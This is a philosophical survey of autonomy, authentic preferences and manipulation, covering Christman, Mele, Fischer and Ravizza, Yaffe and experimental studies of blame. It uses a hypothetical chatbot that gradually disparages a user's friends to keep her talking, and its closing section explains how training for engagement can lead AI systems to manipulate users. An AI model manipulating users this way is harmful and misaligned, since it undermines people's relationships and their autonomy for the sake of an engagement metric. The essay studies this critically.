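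The test also applies to people who never reflect at all. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Politics of Persons* objects to this on two grounds. First, someone could spend her whole life without asking what a good life is and still count as fully autonomous, provided that she would not have been alienated if she had asked. Second, other people must work out what her answer would have been, which fits badly with Christman's insistence that people should speak for themselves. Ada's friends would be in this position. They could show her the logs, but until then they can only guess how she would react, and they are not neutral.

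Requiring everyone to actually reflect on their commitments can do harm. Christman imagines a woman who tells her partner of many years at breakfast that she has been reflecting on her commitment to the relationship. Even if she concludes that she is more committed than ever, the announcement may shake the partner badly. Examining a commitment can also weaken it in the person who holds it. A hypothetical test avoids this damage, but someone then has to guess what the person would conclude if they reflected.

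### How much alienation is too much?

Ada's most likely reaction to the logs is milder than the two I have described. She is irritated and somewhat embarrassed, and she thinks less of the developer, but she stays in with the chatbot on Friday. Is she alienated from her preference?

Quante argues that the test gives no clear answer, because Christman moves between "alienation" and "deep alienation" without settling which one matters. A person evaluating one of her traits can reach at least six results. She can approve of it wholeheartedly or with reservations, reject it mildly or so violently that she can hardly function, regard it as unimportant, or put off judging it. Christman rightly denies that autonomy requires wholehearted approval. But he contrasts it only with violent rejection and so skips the cases in between, where most people are most of the time. If mild rejection is enough to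 destroy autonomy, the test is about as demanding as the one it replaced. If only violent rejection is enough, the test excludes only someone who is, in Christman's words, "unable to present a minimally settled sense of herself to others", and few victims of manipulation would be in that state on learning the truth.

The wording of the fourth clause suggests something less drastic than a breakdown. A person can feel constricted by a value and calmly conclude that it has no place in her life. But the clause doesn't give a way to tell how close the irritated Ada is to that conclusion.

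Quante also doubts that rejecting a trait shows any lack of autonomy. If Ada reads the logs and decides that she must give up her view of her friends, she is governing herself in making that decision. Being unable to act, or to get rid of the view, would show a lack of autonomy. For this reason he thinks we should presume that people are autonomous until someone raises a specific doubt. Christman agrees at least that an autonomous person must be able to alter the traits that alienate her. If Ada renounces her view on Sunday but by Friday still cannot help finding everyone draining at dinner, she is in much the same position as the unwilling addict.

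Some people are alienated from a trait yet regard it as their own, a condition Killmister calls authentic alienation in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*. Her main example is Isaac in the film *Manhattan*, who pursues a seventeen-year-old student. On her reading, he knows that his desire is unreasonable and treats this as one more reason to act on it, because he is just that kind of man. She thinks there are real people like this, such as those who knowingly sabotage their careers or relationships and see this as an expression of who they are. In two related cases, a person acts on a desire she does not see as her own. One eats a snack cake she does not like, out of curiosity about a desire so unlike her. Another gives in to a desire in order to punish herself for having it, as Plato's Leontius may have done when he ran up to some corpses and told his eyes to take a good look.

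Killmister thinks a test of alienation would count at least some of these people as not autonomous, even though they are doing what they think they have reason to do. She therefore separates two kinds of endorsement: regarding an attitude as reasonable and treating it as a reason for action. Isaac treats his desire as a reason for action but doesn't regard it as reasonable.

Christman has a partial defence. The fourth clause requires a judgement that the trait has no place in an acceptable life story, and the self-saboteur's story may centre on her sabotage, so she passes the test. But this verdict leaves out her low opinion of the trait. It may also not be stable, because Rodríguez Apólito notes that Christman later suggested the feeling alone might be enough evidence of the judgement. Ada might think she has become a ridiculous hermit and enjoy it. Her friends would learn more from Killmister's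 two questions than from a single answer about whether she is alienated.

### When the influence has shaped the person who reflects

So far Ada has been able to judge the logs when she reads them, but Beth is in a worse position. Suppose the dean repents and tells her everything. She thinks about it for months, in many moods, and is grateful to him, because she thinks she would otherwise have wasted her life on things that now seem trivial to her. She is judging the brainwashing by the values it gave her, and by those values it was a favour. Similarly, if the psychologists told Sally on the afternoon of the murder what they had done, she would judge it by Chuck's values and might well be glad to be rid of her kindness.

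Christman recognised this problem in Robert Young's theory. Young proposed in 1980 that people are autonomous if, once they become conscious of how their socialisation shaped them, they can either free themselves of desires they would prefer not to have or identify with motives they had not recognised before. *Autonomy and Personal History* contains the obvious objection that the conditioning might be so strong that the person goes on identifying with the desire even after she learns where it came from. Christman thought his own view avoided this objection because he had dropped identification and added conditions on the reflection.

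Dropping identification does not help much. Conditioning that can produce approval can also produce a lack of alienation, which is less.

The 2009 version is in one way more exposed to the objection than the 1991 version. In 1991 Christman asked whether the person would have resisted while the desire was developing. Beth would have, because she still had her old values, at least when the brainwashers began. In 2009 he asks how the person would react now, so the test relies on the judgment of the Beth whom the brainwashing produced, and she is grateful for it. He had good reasons for the change, since it solved the piano problem and also helps with childhood, when a person has few values from which to resist anything. The woman whose guardians raised her to revere the founder of a sect might not have resisted at any age, but as an adult she can at least look back on how she was raised.

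Whether Beth passes then depends on the fifth clause, which concerns factors that distort reflection. Christman included it to prevent a regress in which manipulation affects first the choice and then the reflection on the choice. His examples are drugs that prevent settled concentration, torture or intimidation that stops a person from considering alternatives, and an education that severely limits her chances to raise questions and reach minimally independent conclusions. The last of these might cover the woman raised in the sect. None of them covers Beth, who concentrates well, is afraid of nobody and questions things as part of her job. Rodríguez Apólito takes Christman's safeguards to exclude deception and manipulation at the time of the reflection, but not to rule out any particular kind of past. She regards this as a strength because it allows people with terrible histories to become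 autonomous. But Beth's brainwashing ended long ago, so on this reading she passes the test.

The fifth clause can also be read more broadly, since Christman describes distorting factors as ones that "guarantee that the self-appraisal in question has a particular result". Beth's implanted values arguably guarantee that she will approve of them, but much ordinary upbringing has the same effect. A woman whose parents taught her to hate cruelty will approve of hating cruelty whenever she thinks about it, even if she learns exactly how they taught her. If the clause excludes every influence of this kind, she is not autonomous in hating cruelty, which is one of the best things about her. If it excludes the dean's influence but not her parents', it seems to assume the distinction that the test was supposed to explain.

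Quante reaches a similar difficulty by asking whose standards govern the hypothetical reflection. If they are the person's own, whatever is wrong with her actual reflection will also be wrong with the imagined one, and Beth's imagined approval will be no better than her real approval. If they are general standards that an observer finds plausible, the observer can conclude that Beth *ought* to be alienated, but her own biography, which was the point of the theory, no longer matters.

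Christman has largely admitted the problem. In his chapter in Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), he reports the objection, which he associates with Sarah Buss, that even hypothetical reflection can be manipulated and that nobody can explain what makes reflection "adequate" without already knowing what self-government is. He calls his earlier account "in crucial ways undertheorized". His revised proposal gives reflection a smaller role. A person acts as a certain kind of person, such as a mother or a teacher, and doing so normally strengthens her sense that being that kind of person is worthwhile. Alienation is a breakdown of this process, which she may notice as shame or inner conflict. This revision makes the theory less intellectual and removes the suspicion that a higher self is judging a lower one. But it doesn't help with Beth, because every paper she finishes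 strengthens her sense that being a philosopher is worthwhile, so the process works as well in her as in Ann.

Shaped reflection can also produce the opposite mistake. Christman discusses Jude, in Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who is in love with his cousin Sue while still married to Arabella. Jude has had a strict Christian upbringing, and when he reflects on his feelings he misdescribes them as friendly concern for a relative. His jealousy and his cold sweats at the thought of losing her are better evidence of what he feels. If he judged his love by the standards he grew up with, he would disown it, although it is more his own than those standards are. So neither alienation from a desire nor the absence of alienation is enough to show whether the desire is authentic.

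The test is still useful in these cases, but they suggest that it is only as reliable as the part of the person that the influence left alone. In history (b) the chatbot changed Ada's opinion of some friends, but not her loyalty, her dislike of being played for money, or her idea of what counts as fair comment on an absent person. She would use these to assess the logs, so her reaction would be good evidence of whether the preference is her own. In a variant of this history, the chatbot also tells her over the same months, whenever the subject comes up, that everyone's opinions come from somewhere and that only insecure people worry about where. She reads the logs and shrugs. Her shrug resembles that of the Ada who had half known it for years, but it deserves much less trust, because the chatbot influenced the standard she uses to judge what it did. Christman's test does not distinguish these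 two reactions, unless the fifth clause does so by some criterion that he has not given.

### Wanting an odd process

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), Christman argued against forbidding certain processes outright, regardless of the person's reaction to them. For any process that is supposed to destroy autonomy, he could imagine a person who would autonomously want her choices to come about in that way. The process would then be her chosen means to what she wants, and it would be strange to deny that she governs herself merely because her means are unconventional.

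Suppose someone who is terrified of spiders pays a hypnotist, who removes the fear by a method that involves no argument and that she could not follow if she tried. Few people would deny that her new calm is her own. Or suppose that Ada had decided, after much thought, that she was too soft-hearted to drop friends who treated her badly, and had told the chatbot to describe them as draining whenever she mentioned them. The remarks would be the same, word for word, as in history (b) and would affect her in the same way, but she would be using the chatbot to carry out her own decision.

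The argument establishes less than Christman wanted. It counts against a ban without exceptions, and the obvious amendment is to allow influences the person arranged herself. The argument also assumes that the earlier wish was autonomous. If the chatbot had talked Ada into wanting its help with her friends, her instruction to it would settle nothing, and we would have to ask how she came to give it.

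## Conditions on how values were acquired

Under Christman's test, whether a value is authentic depends on how the person would react if she reflected on her history. Weimer therefore calls the test sensitive to history but not strictly historical, and he expects it to have trouble with pairs like Ann and Beth. A more direct approach ignores the person's reaction and counts a value as defective if it arose in the wrong way, however grateful she is for it now.

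Many ordinary properties depend on the past like this. McKenna (2012), in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, describes two burns that look exactly alike, only one of which is a sunburn, because only one came from the sun. He also distinguishes negative historical conditions, which require a person to lack a certain kind of past, from positive ones, which require her to have one. A newborn baby has a clean criminal record, which is a negative condition, but not a driving licence, which is a positive one because its holder must have passed a test.

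McKenna adds that nearly everyone should accept a trivial role for history. Suppose two equally drunk drivers crash, one of whom chose to drink while the other was force-fed two bottles of tequila. Only the first is responsible for the crash, because of his earlier choice to drink. The dispute concerns direct responsibility, which does not derive wholly from something the person did earlier.

### Values a person cannot shed

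Mele's first negative condition, from his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, concerns having a value rather than acting on it. In his thin sense of "value", a person values something if she is motivated towards it and believes it is good. As Weimer sets out the condition, a person is compelled to have a value if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, such as the capacity to assess and revise her values rationally, and the bypassing left her practically unable to shed it. Secret brainwashing clearly counts as bypassing, but philosophers disagree about what else does. A person who is compelled to have a value does not have it authentically, and so is not autonomous in having it.

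A person is "practically unable to shed" a value when her own psychology prevents her from bringing about the conditions that would let her give it up, and those conditions will not otherwise arise. A man who cannot talk himself out of a grudge does not meet this definition if his enemy is about to apologise and the apology would end the grudge.

Mele allowed two exceptions. The first covers people who arrange the bypassing themselves, such as a woman who pays a hypnotist to remove her fear of spiders. The second covers people who have, or once had, other attitudes that would support identifying with the new value, unless those attitudes are themselves unsheddable and came from bypassing the person did not ask for. If a hypnotist secretly implants a love of Handel in someone who has always thought music one of the best things in life, the second exception probably applies.

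Being unable to shed a value is not a defect in itself. McKenna says that how much he values his wife's welfare is not up to him right now, and he suspects that most people cannot shed most of their values at any given moment. Ann may be as unable as Beth to shed her devotion to philosophy, but brainwashers caused Beth's inability, while Ann's grew out of years of her own reflection and work.

The 1995 condition identifies only one way a value can fail to be autonomous. It misses Alice's craving for heroin, because she planned it. Weimer therefore adds that the person must now be inclined and able to review a value rationally when new evidence calls for it, and able to change the value if the review goes against it. He illustrates this with Martin Luther, who reportedly told the Diet of Worms that he could do no other than stand by his views. Suppose someone had shown Luther reliable evidence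 the evening before that a rebellious translator had inserted the biblical passages he relied on. If Luther could not take this in, or took it in but could not adjust his views, Weimer would begin to doubt that his commitment was autonomous. Otherwise, the firmness of Luther's commitment does not count against its autonomy.

### Mele's four clauses

Mele's 2019 condition, which he quotes in full in his 2025 paper, is about responsibility for an action. Under this condition, an agent does not act freely, and is not morally responsible for what she does, if all of the following are true:

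1. For years, until manipulators intervened, her values prevented her from acquiring even a desire to do that kind of thing.

2. She was morally responsible for having those long-standing values.

3. Very recent manipulation, to which she did not consent and for which she is not responsible, suddenly and radically transformed her values and made the action attractive to her.

4. The transformation left her without effective contrary values of her own. Either she can still refrain, but the only values that help her do so come from the manipulation and are radically unlike the ones it erased, or her new values make her unable to refrain, in the way that Luther was unable to back down.

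Sally, the kind woman who wakes up with Chuck's values, meets all four clauses. The first distinguishes her from someone whom manipulators merely push towards something that already tempted him. The second covers the work she had put into becoming kind. The third excludes people who agree to their own transformation.

The fourth clause is easiest to understand by asking what could have stopped Sally from killing George. Fear of prison might have, since she goes ahead only because she thinks she can get away with it. But Chuck has that kind of caution too, and hers would not have come from her old kindness. If the psychologists had failed to remove some of her old compassion, she would have had a value of her own to help her resist, and her failure to use it might have been her fault.

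Together, these conditions are sufficient for a lack of responsibility, but Mele does not claim that each is necessary. He only wanted to refute the view that an agent's history never bears on direct responsibility, and a narrow condition suits that purpose because it is harder to attack. But it also excludes many troubling cases. Natalie, whose case appears in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, a survey by De Marco and Cyr, doesn't meet the third clause, because a storm, not a manipulator, changed her values. Even Beth may not meet the first, because she presumably sometimes wanted to spend a long day at philosophy, even when she valued many things above it. The 1995 condition fits her better.

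Some of Mele's verdicts go beyond the clauses. In his 2025 paper he describes Mike, a little rascal whose values manipulators replace overnight with a nicer child's. The next day Mike is kind to a playmate. Mike is too young to have long-standing values for which he is responsible, so the clauses do not apply. Mele is nonetheless "strongly disinclined" to hold him responsible for the kindness, because manipulators implanted his new values without his consent, these are very different from his old ones, and he would have had no chance of doing the good deed without the implanted values. Mele gives no general rule for weighing these reasons and acknowledges that he has never offered an analysis of moral responsibility.

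### Taking responsibility

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed a much more demanding, positive condition in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They hold that a person is responsible for an action only if the mechanism that produced it (the kind of process behind it, such as ordinary practical reasoning) responds suitably to reasons and is her own.

The first requirement is about the present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art*, a supplement to its entry on compatibilism, illustrates it with a woman who is having a wonderful time at a dance. She would not stop waltzing for $100 but would for $1,000. If the mechanism behind her choice is suitably responsive, she would also stop for $1,001, because stopping only for exactly $1,000 would not be a sane pattern of response. She need not respond to every good reason, and might keep waltzing even after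 hearing that her mother had been hurt.

The theory's historical requirement is that the mechanism be her own. She makes it her own by taking responsibility for it. *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (Fischer, 2006) gives three conditions for doing so. She must see herself as the source of her behaviour, in that her choices have effects in the world. She must accept that she is a fair target of the reactive attitudes, such as resentment and respect, because of how she makes those choices. And she must base this view of herself on the evidence in an appropriate way. Children normally meet these conditions as they grow up. A boy who breaks his sister's toy sees her cry, is blamed for it, and gradually learns that the blame makes sense.

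Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, apply the theory to Mary, who has always strongly supported a woman's right to choose abortion. Without her knowledge, a surgeon implants preferences opposed to that right. Mary would still change her mind if she saw good reason to. They judge that she is not at first responsible for acting on her new preferences, because she has not yet taken responsibility for the mechanism behind them. She may take responsibility for it later, perhaps soon after the operation.

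Fischer and Ravizza give the same verdict on Judith, a peaceful woman in whom scientists implant a very strong but resistible urge to be violent. She hits a friend she has met for coffee, though she would have held back if that had been the only way to save the earth from nuclear annihilation. The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks she is to blame because she gives in to an urge she could have resisted. Fischer and Ravizza find this too severe.

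Fischer and Ravizza's explanation of these verdicts depends on how we tell one mechanism from another. If Mary is still using ordinary practical reasoning, she took responsibility for it long ago, so she is responsible from the first morning. They reply that practical reasoning is different in kind when someone has directly implanted crucial inputs to it, but they admit that they have no worked-out theory of when two mechanisms differ. Without one, they seem to count Mary's mechanism as new because a surgeon tampered with it. If so, her lack of ownership cannot explain why the tampering matters.

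Taking responsibility later is no easier to explain. Fischer and Ravizza suggest that Mary could learn of the surgery and accept her new preferences. But she would judge them partly by the values the surgeon gave her, just as Beth does when she thanks the dean. Requiring appropriate evidence might rule this out, but that requirement is at least as hard to apply as Christman's requirement of undistorted reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related worry, that a sufficiently skilled manipulator could give people the required beliefs about themselves by whatever means the theory counts as appropriate.

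### Agents with no past

A negative condition and a positive one can have the same result for every ordinary adult. To tell them apart, philosophers have imagined agents with no past.

Mele's Athena magically comes into existence as an adult with a full set of beliefs, desires and values. She can shed any of her values at once. Mele argues that if she keeps them, she may have them autonomously from her first moment, and so could be responsible for her first action. A negative condition allows this because nobody has manipulated her, but any condition that requires her to have acted before rules it out.

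Athena may be impossible, though. On Donald Davidson's view, a creature created by magic would have no thoughts, because thoughts need the right causal connections to the world. Mele's minutelings avoid this difficulty. Scientists grow cloned human bodies and keep them unconscious for years, then give one the complete psychological profile of an actual person, including apparent memories. It wakes up, faces a morally important decision, makes it, and dies within a minute. Its thoughts have a suitable causal history because they come from a real person's. But the minuteling may be that same person in a second place, in which case this decision is not its first. Mele thinks they are two different people, but he takes no position on whether the minuteling is responsible.

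These examples give us little basis for choosing between theories. Mele suggests that if they fail, we may have learned something about what it takes to be an agent, or to be the same person, but little about responsibility. He also shows how easily we can turn a negative condition into a positive one, by adding that the agent must have acted at least once before. Ishtiyaque Haji, whom Mele quotes, offers a compromise on which responsibility does not require a past, but anyone who has one must have one of the right sort.

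In *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism* (2021), McKenna suggests a minimal positive requirement, that the agent must have a history free of responsibility-defeating events such as severe manipulation. Athena fails this requirement because she has no history. For agents who do have one, the requirement gives the same result as a negative condition that rules out the same events. McKenna's proposal shows that we can accept a positive requirement without Fischer and Ravizza's elaborate account of ownership. However, it does not specify which events defeat responsibility, which was also the difficulty with Dworkin's procedural independence.

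### Phil's implanted belief

Mele's example of Phil is a better test of Fischer and Ravizza's condition, because Phil has an ordinary past. He is a philosopher who comes to believe that nobody is morally responsible for anything. He still cares about other people and acts accordingly, but he does not think he is a fair target of resentment or respect. He therefore fails the second condition for taking responsibility, although he seems as responsible as anyone else. Fischer and Ravizza replied that Phil is not engaged in his own behaviour in the right way, and compared him to a sailor who knows his rudder is broken. Fischer later conceded that the two cases may differ in an important way, because Phil knows that his choices have effects, while the sailor knows that his will not steer the boat. Fischer was willing to consider dropping the second condition.

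In 2025 Mele imagined a case in which surgeons implant the missing belief in Phil overnight. Phil now believes that he can deserve credit and blame, and that faulty philosophy had misled him. Nothing in his experience as an agent contributes to this belief. The next morning he spends several hours helping to build a house for a charity, as he often does, but this time he thinks he deserves some credit. Mele doubts that most readers could be persuaded that Phil deserves none. Even those who think Phil needs the belief may not think he must have acquired it from the consequences of his past actions.

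The surgery hardly affects why Phil goes to the building site. He was already generous, and the implanted belief changes only what he thinks he deserves for it. But Sally kills George because of her implanted values. So Phil's case suggests that the origin of an attitude matters most when the attitude helps to explain what the person does.

If Fischer dropped the second condition, neither version of Phil would be a problem, since Phil has always known from experience that his choices have effects. But Mary has always known this too, so Fischer and Ravizza's verdict about her would then depend almost entirely on the claim that the surgeon gave her a new mechanism.

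In the 2025 paper, Mele concludes that opponents of internalism are safest defending only a negative condition. He sees no good reason so far to think a plausible positive condition would add much. This seems right as far as manipulation cases go, since they show that certain events can undermine responsibility but not that responsibility requires any particular earlier event. McKenna is not convinced that even the negative condition is established. In 2012 he defended the structural view as a live option while remaining officially agnostic.

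### Ada and slow influence

In history (b), Ada does not meet Mele's first clause, because her old values never prevented her from wanting a quiet evening at home. She does not meet the third, because the change was gradual and may no longer be very recent. She does not meet the fourth, because she can still draw on her old loyalty if she wants to accept an invitation. She may well have been responsible for caring about her friends, as the second clause requires, but Mele's condition applies only when all four clauses hold. It therefore does not settle whether Ada's preference in history (b) is authentic.

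The 1995 condition comes closer to covering Ada's case, because it does not require a sudden change or firm earlier values. But she can probably shed her preference. She could accept a few invitations, and a few good evenings might be enough. Even if she never thinks of trying this, a friend who turns up with the logs might change her mind. She has also always liked peace and quiet, which might bring her under Mele's second exception. Weimer's addition would apply to her only if she had stopped responding to evidence, for example if she put every enjoyable evening out down to luck.

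Fischer and Ravizza would probably count her as responsible for staying in. She took responsibility for her practical reasoning years ago, and the chatbot influenced it by talking to her, without anything like surgery. This is plausible as a verdict on responsibility, since a friend whose messages she ignores for a month has some reason to resent it. But it leaves open how much her approval of the preference should count as evidence that she is better off. On McKenna's minimal requirement, her responsibility depends on whether the chatbot's remarks, none of which is a responsibility-defeating event on its own, add up to one.

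A more extreme case shows that speed cannot be what matters most. Suppose that the psychologists take six years over Sally instead of one night. Each month they weaken one of her kind values and strengthen one of Chuck's, by too little for her to notice, and each month she approves of the result by the previous month's standards. When she finally kills George, her transformation has not been sudden and most of it is not recent, so she does not meet the third clause. Yet it would be strange if the psychologists had made her responsible for the murder just by working slowly. Slowness matters when it gives a person a real chance to notice what is happening and object, and the psychologists made sure that Sally had no such chance.

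Mele's clauses also do not cover people who had no firm values to overturn. One example is a nineteen-year-old who has just moved to a city where he knows nobody and has never thought much about what friends are for. Over his first year, the same chatbot convinces him that people are draining, and he comes to approve of living without them. The first two clauses cannot apply to him because he had no long-standing values about friendship to be responsible for. He may be worse off than Ada, who can at least remember enjoying her friends' company.

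Mele's reasons for excusing Mike are more useful in these cases than his clauses. Neither Ada nor the nineteen-year-old agreed to let a chatbot turn them against other people. Ada's new view is very different from her old one, but this reason doesn't apply to the nineteen-year-old, who had no old view. It is harder to say whether they would have ended up with the same preferences without the chatbot. In history (c), an early start and a long journey home were enough to change Ada's mind. If her new job would have had that effect anyway, the chatbot did not affect her final view, though it still disparaged her friends to keep her talking. Mele's remaining reason is that manipulators implanted Mike's values. This applies to Ada only if a chatbot can implant a view by repeating remarks that she hears, understands and could have disputed.

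## What makes an influence manipulative

The conditions discussed so far don't settle whether the chatbot in history (b) implanted Ada's view, because they leave open what counts as implanting. Mele's 1995 condition relies on the idea of bypassing, and his 2019 clauses rely on the idea of manipulation. Both ideas must be defined so that they exclude what Ada's friends did when they argued with her in history (a). Otherwise, nearly everyone's preferences would be inauthentic under these conditions.

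De Marco and Cyr divide explanations of what is wrong with manipulation into two families. On bypassing views, the problem is that a person's attitudes were changed without engaging her capacities to assess, accept or reject them. Sally, for example, had no chance to assess her new values because the psychologists rewrote them while she slept. On manipulator-focused views, the problem is that the person became subject to another agent's will, as Sally did when she killed George because other people wanted her to. Both kinds of view imply that Sally is excused, so philosophers have looked for cases that have only one of these features.

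### Natalie, Ernie and Carl

Natalie is as gentle as Sally until an electromagnetic storm passes over her house one night and changes her values in the same way. She wakes up, thinks it over and kills her neighbour. Many people excuse her as readily as they excuse Sally, and a bypassing view explains why, because the storm gave her nothing to assess either. A manipulator-focused view gives no grounds for excusing her, since there was no manipulator, and its defenders are often happy to accept this. Taken literally, Mele's 2019 clauses do not cover her. But De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, replaces "manipulation" with "bypassing" in those clauses, because Mele says elsewhere that he means his view to apply even without a manipulator. Natalie then meets all four clauses.

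Ernie's case involves a manipulator but no bypassing. Diana, a goddess who knows the laws of her deterministic universe and its exact state, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She creates a zygote in Mary, knowing that it will grow into a man who will bring the event about. Ernie grows up, forms his values much as other people do, and brings about the event when Diana planned. Bernie's life is exactly the same, except that his zygote came about in the ordinary way. Many people judge that Ernie is less responsible than Bernie, or not responsible at all. A manipulator-focused view can explain this judgment by pointing to Diana, but a bypassing view cannot, because Ernie did not exist when she acted and so had no capacities to bypass. Some philosophers doubt that the verdict needs explaining. Fischer thinks Ernie is responsible even though Sally is not, and Mele treats this as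 a possibility.

We learn more about the authority of preferences from Natalie's case than from Ernie's. Suppose the storm had given her a passion for sailing instead. On the first morning, that passion would be as poor a guide to her welfare as Beth's love of philosophy was to Beth's. Ernie may love sailing too. If Diana never thought about this, he came to love it by trying things and keeping the ones he enjoyed, so his preference is as good a guide to his welfare as Bernie's is to Bernie's. To judge how far to rely on someone's approval, it helps more to know whether something bypassed her capacities than whether someone had plans for her.

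But bypassing can also be harmless. In Mele's example, Carl has committed to eating no snacks for six months. Every day he feels a few medium-strength urges to have one, which he can always resist, though he occasionally gives in. A manipulator flashes subliminal messages that give him about one extra urge a day, and he gives in to about 5% of the extra urges. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating a snack depends on whether the urge arose normally or came from a message. De Marco adds that everyday influences may well change our attitudes by bypassing too, so anyone who thinks bypassing always removes responsibility risks excusing much of what people do. Bypassing theorists therefore also require the change to be significant.

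Carl's case is also a problem for manipulator-focused views. Robyn Repko Waller proposed in 2014 that a person deserves less blame for an action if another agent effectively intended it and intervened to bring it about, unless the person deliberately got that agent to intend it. Carl meets these conditions when he eats in response to a message, but also when he eats after a friend tells him that he has been cranky and should have a Snickers. Waller points out that the reduction in blame may be very small. De Marco and Cyr reply that Ernie meets the same conditions, so her proposal cannot explain why he should be so much less responsible than Carl.

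The messages seem harmless partly because they don't change Carl's resolution. They give him urges he disapproves of, just as he disapproved of the old ones. Suppose the manipulator instead used the messages to weaken the resolution by a tiny amount each day. After six months Carl might approve of snacking and see nothing odd in that, although no single message affected him more than before. A bypassing view that counts only single large changes would not cover this case, just as Mele's third clause does not cover the case in which Sally's psychologists take six years. The view should apply to the total of all changes that come from the same source.

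### Yaffe's account of tracking

Manipulator-focused views need an account of what another agent's will adds to the other causes that shape a person. To provide one, Gideon Yaffe (2003) imagines a prisoner whom someone confines to a dark room from early childhood to make him docile and unlikely to rebel against a particular monarch. Yaffe compares him with an unlucky man who undergoes the same confinement and conditioning through misfortune. Both end up docile, but the captor *tracks* the result. If the prisoner had begun to develop a rebellious streak, the captor would have taken steps to remove it, whereas nobody would have stopped the unlucky man from becoming a rebel, so "fewer lives are available" to the prisoner, as Yaffe puts it.

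De Marco and Cyr point out that the psychologists might die as soon as they have finished with Sally, leaving nobody to watch or correct her, yet her excuse seems just as good. Yaffe could reply that skilled manipulators do their tracking in advance, when they plan for whatever might go wrong. However, having fewer lives available does not always remove responsibility. In an example of Frankfurt's, a neuroscientist secretly monitors a man and will make him choose a certain option if he is about to choose anything else. The man chooses it on his own, for his own reasons. He still seems responsible, even though he could not have ended up choosing differently.

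Yaffe could require the manipulator to have actually intervened, which would deal with Frankfurt's example but not with cases where the manipulator succeeds by luck. Suppose a novice brain surgeon tries to turn the gentle Nelida into a killer and succeeds by a fluke, while most of his other patients die and one develops an obsession he didn't intend. The surgeon had too little control over the outcome to have tracked it, but Nelida seems as excusable as Sally.

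In another pair of cases, Mac is driving a truck that carries a machine for altering people's values by radio. He hits a rumble strip, a coffee cup falls on the button, and the signal turns Claudia, who is asleep on a passing bus, into a murderer. On Yaffe's view, Claudia has an excuse if Mac was already on his way to do this to her deliberately, because he was then tracking her, but not if she is a stranger to him. De Marco and Cyr find this strange, because the signal, the accident and the effect on Claudia are the same in both cases.

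Views that rely more directly on the manipulator's intention have trouble with unintended results. After killing George, Sally might kill another neighbour who saw her dispose of the body, a second killing that the psychologists neither planned nor foresaw. Or the psychologists might have meant to make her bake a pie for her neighbour and botched the operation. She seems no more responsible in these versions, but Waller's proposal no longer reduces her blame. Yaffe's view may handle the second killing better, because the psychologists controlled how Sally responds to reasons, and that led to the killing.

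De Marco and Cyr think every existing view has to accept some counterintuitive verdict, and they do not conclude that manipulator-focused views are bound to fail. They suspect that Ernie's case explains why most new proposals focus on the manipulator. But they also consider bypassing views viable, and their cases of luck and unintended results favour those views, as storms like Natalie's do.

### Experiments on intention and bypassing

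These arguments depend heavily on intuitions about cases, and psychologists have tested some of those intuitions. Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality*, asked whether people blame someone less when a third party intended him to act as he did. In their first study, 78 American adults read about industrial workers who raid a village for food and kill innocent people after their government has caused a severe shortage. In one version the government destroyed the food stores to provoke the attack, and in the other it destroyed them by accident. The workers knew nothing about the government's intentions. Participants' average agreement that the workers should be blamed was 5.32 when the shortage was an accident and 4.35 when it was planned.

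In a second study, with 334 participants, the government always had a plan, but the workers attacked either the intended village or a different one. Average blame was 3.89 when they attacked the intended village and 4.27 when they attacked the other. Later studies suggest that blame differed because people were more inclined to say the government *made* the workers attack when it had intended the attack.

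Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, separated the manipulator's intention from the method. They ran seven experiments of 480 people each, using six stories. In one story, something falls from a Manhattan skyscraper into a cup of coffee, and a businessman jumps up and knocks over a table, killing a man. Depending on the version, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut, a tourist drops a nut, or a tourist drops a pill that makes the businessman want to kill someone. Participants rated the businessman from 1 to 7 on moral responsibility, free will, blame and causation, and the researchers averaged the four ratings.

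It made no significant difference to these ratings whether a human or a pigeon started the chain of events, whether the tourist dropped the nut intentionally, or whether he foresaw what the businessman would do. Three other changes lowered the ratings. The table describes these changes using the Manhattan story, but its averages cover all six stories, in the versions where the businessman intends to kill.

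| Change to the story | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|
| The tourist wants the businessman to jump up and does not merely foresee it | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| The tourist also wants Cedric to die | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| The tourist uses a mind-controlling drug instead of a nut | 5.42 | 3.63 |

The drug, which bypasses the businessman's deliberation, had by far the largest effect and was the only one of these changes to bring the average below the scale's midpoint. The effect of intention also worked in reverse, with people holding the tourist somewhat less responsible when the businessman also meant to kill. The businessman's intention cannot have influenced the tourist, who acted first, so Murray and Lombrozo suggest that this effect is not specific to manipulation.

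De Marco and Cyr doubt that either set of experiments supports a manipulator-focused view. The differences Phillips and Shaw found are small, and nobody in their stories undergoes a reversal of values like Sally's. In the Manhattan story, the drug turns an apparently normal businessman into a killer, while the man whose coffee the pigeon hits would already rather kill than be scalded. The size of the businessman's change might explain the lower ratings just as well as the tourist's plan does.

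The experiments also do not test a case like Natalie's, because whenever Murray and Lombrozo's stories involve bypassing, someone intends it. The closest evidence they cite is a 2013 study by Adam Feltz, in which participants excused a man less when a brain tumour "manipulated" him than when an intentional agent did. So ordinary people's judgments of blame seem to depend on intention as well as bypassing. None of these studies addressed whether the manipulated person's preferences still deserve respect or trust.

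### Influence that nobody planned

Suppose the developer of Ada's chatbot never considered her friends. Its engineers rewarded the system in training for longer conversations, and remarks about draining friends kept users talking, so the system came to produce more of them. The engineers wanted Ada to keep talking, but the change in her view of her friends was as accidental as Sally's extra killing. If manipulation requires someone to intend the resulting attitude, history (b) involves no manipulation.

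*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways this can happen. Language models learn from human writing and can imitate its manipulative parts. Systems that developers optimise for clicks, viewing time or approval can also score well by manipulating the people who supply these. For example, a recommender system might steer someone into a long video series that she keeps watching only because she has already spent so much time on it.

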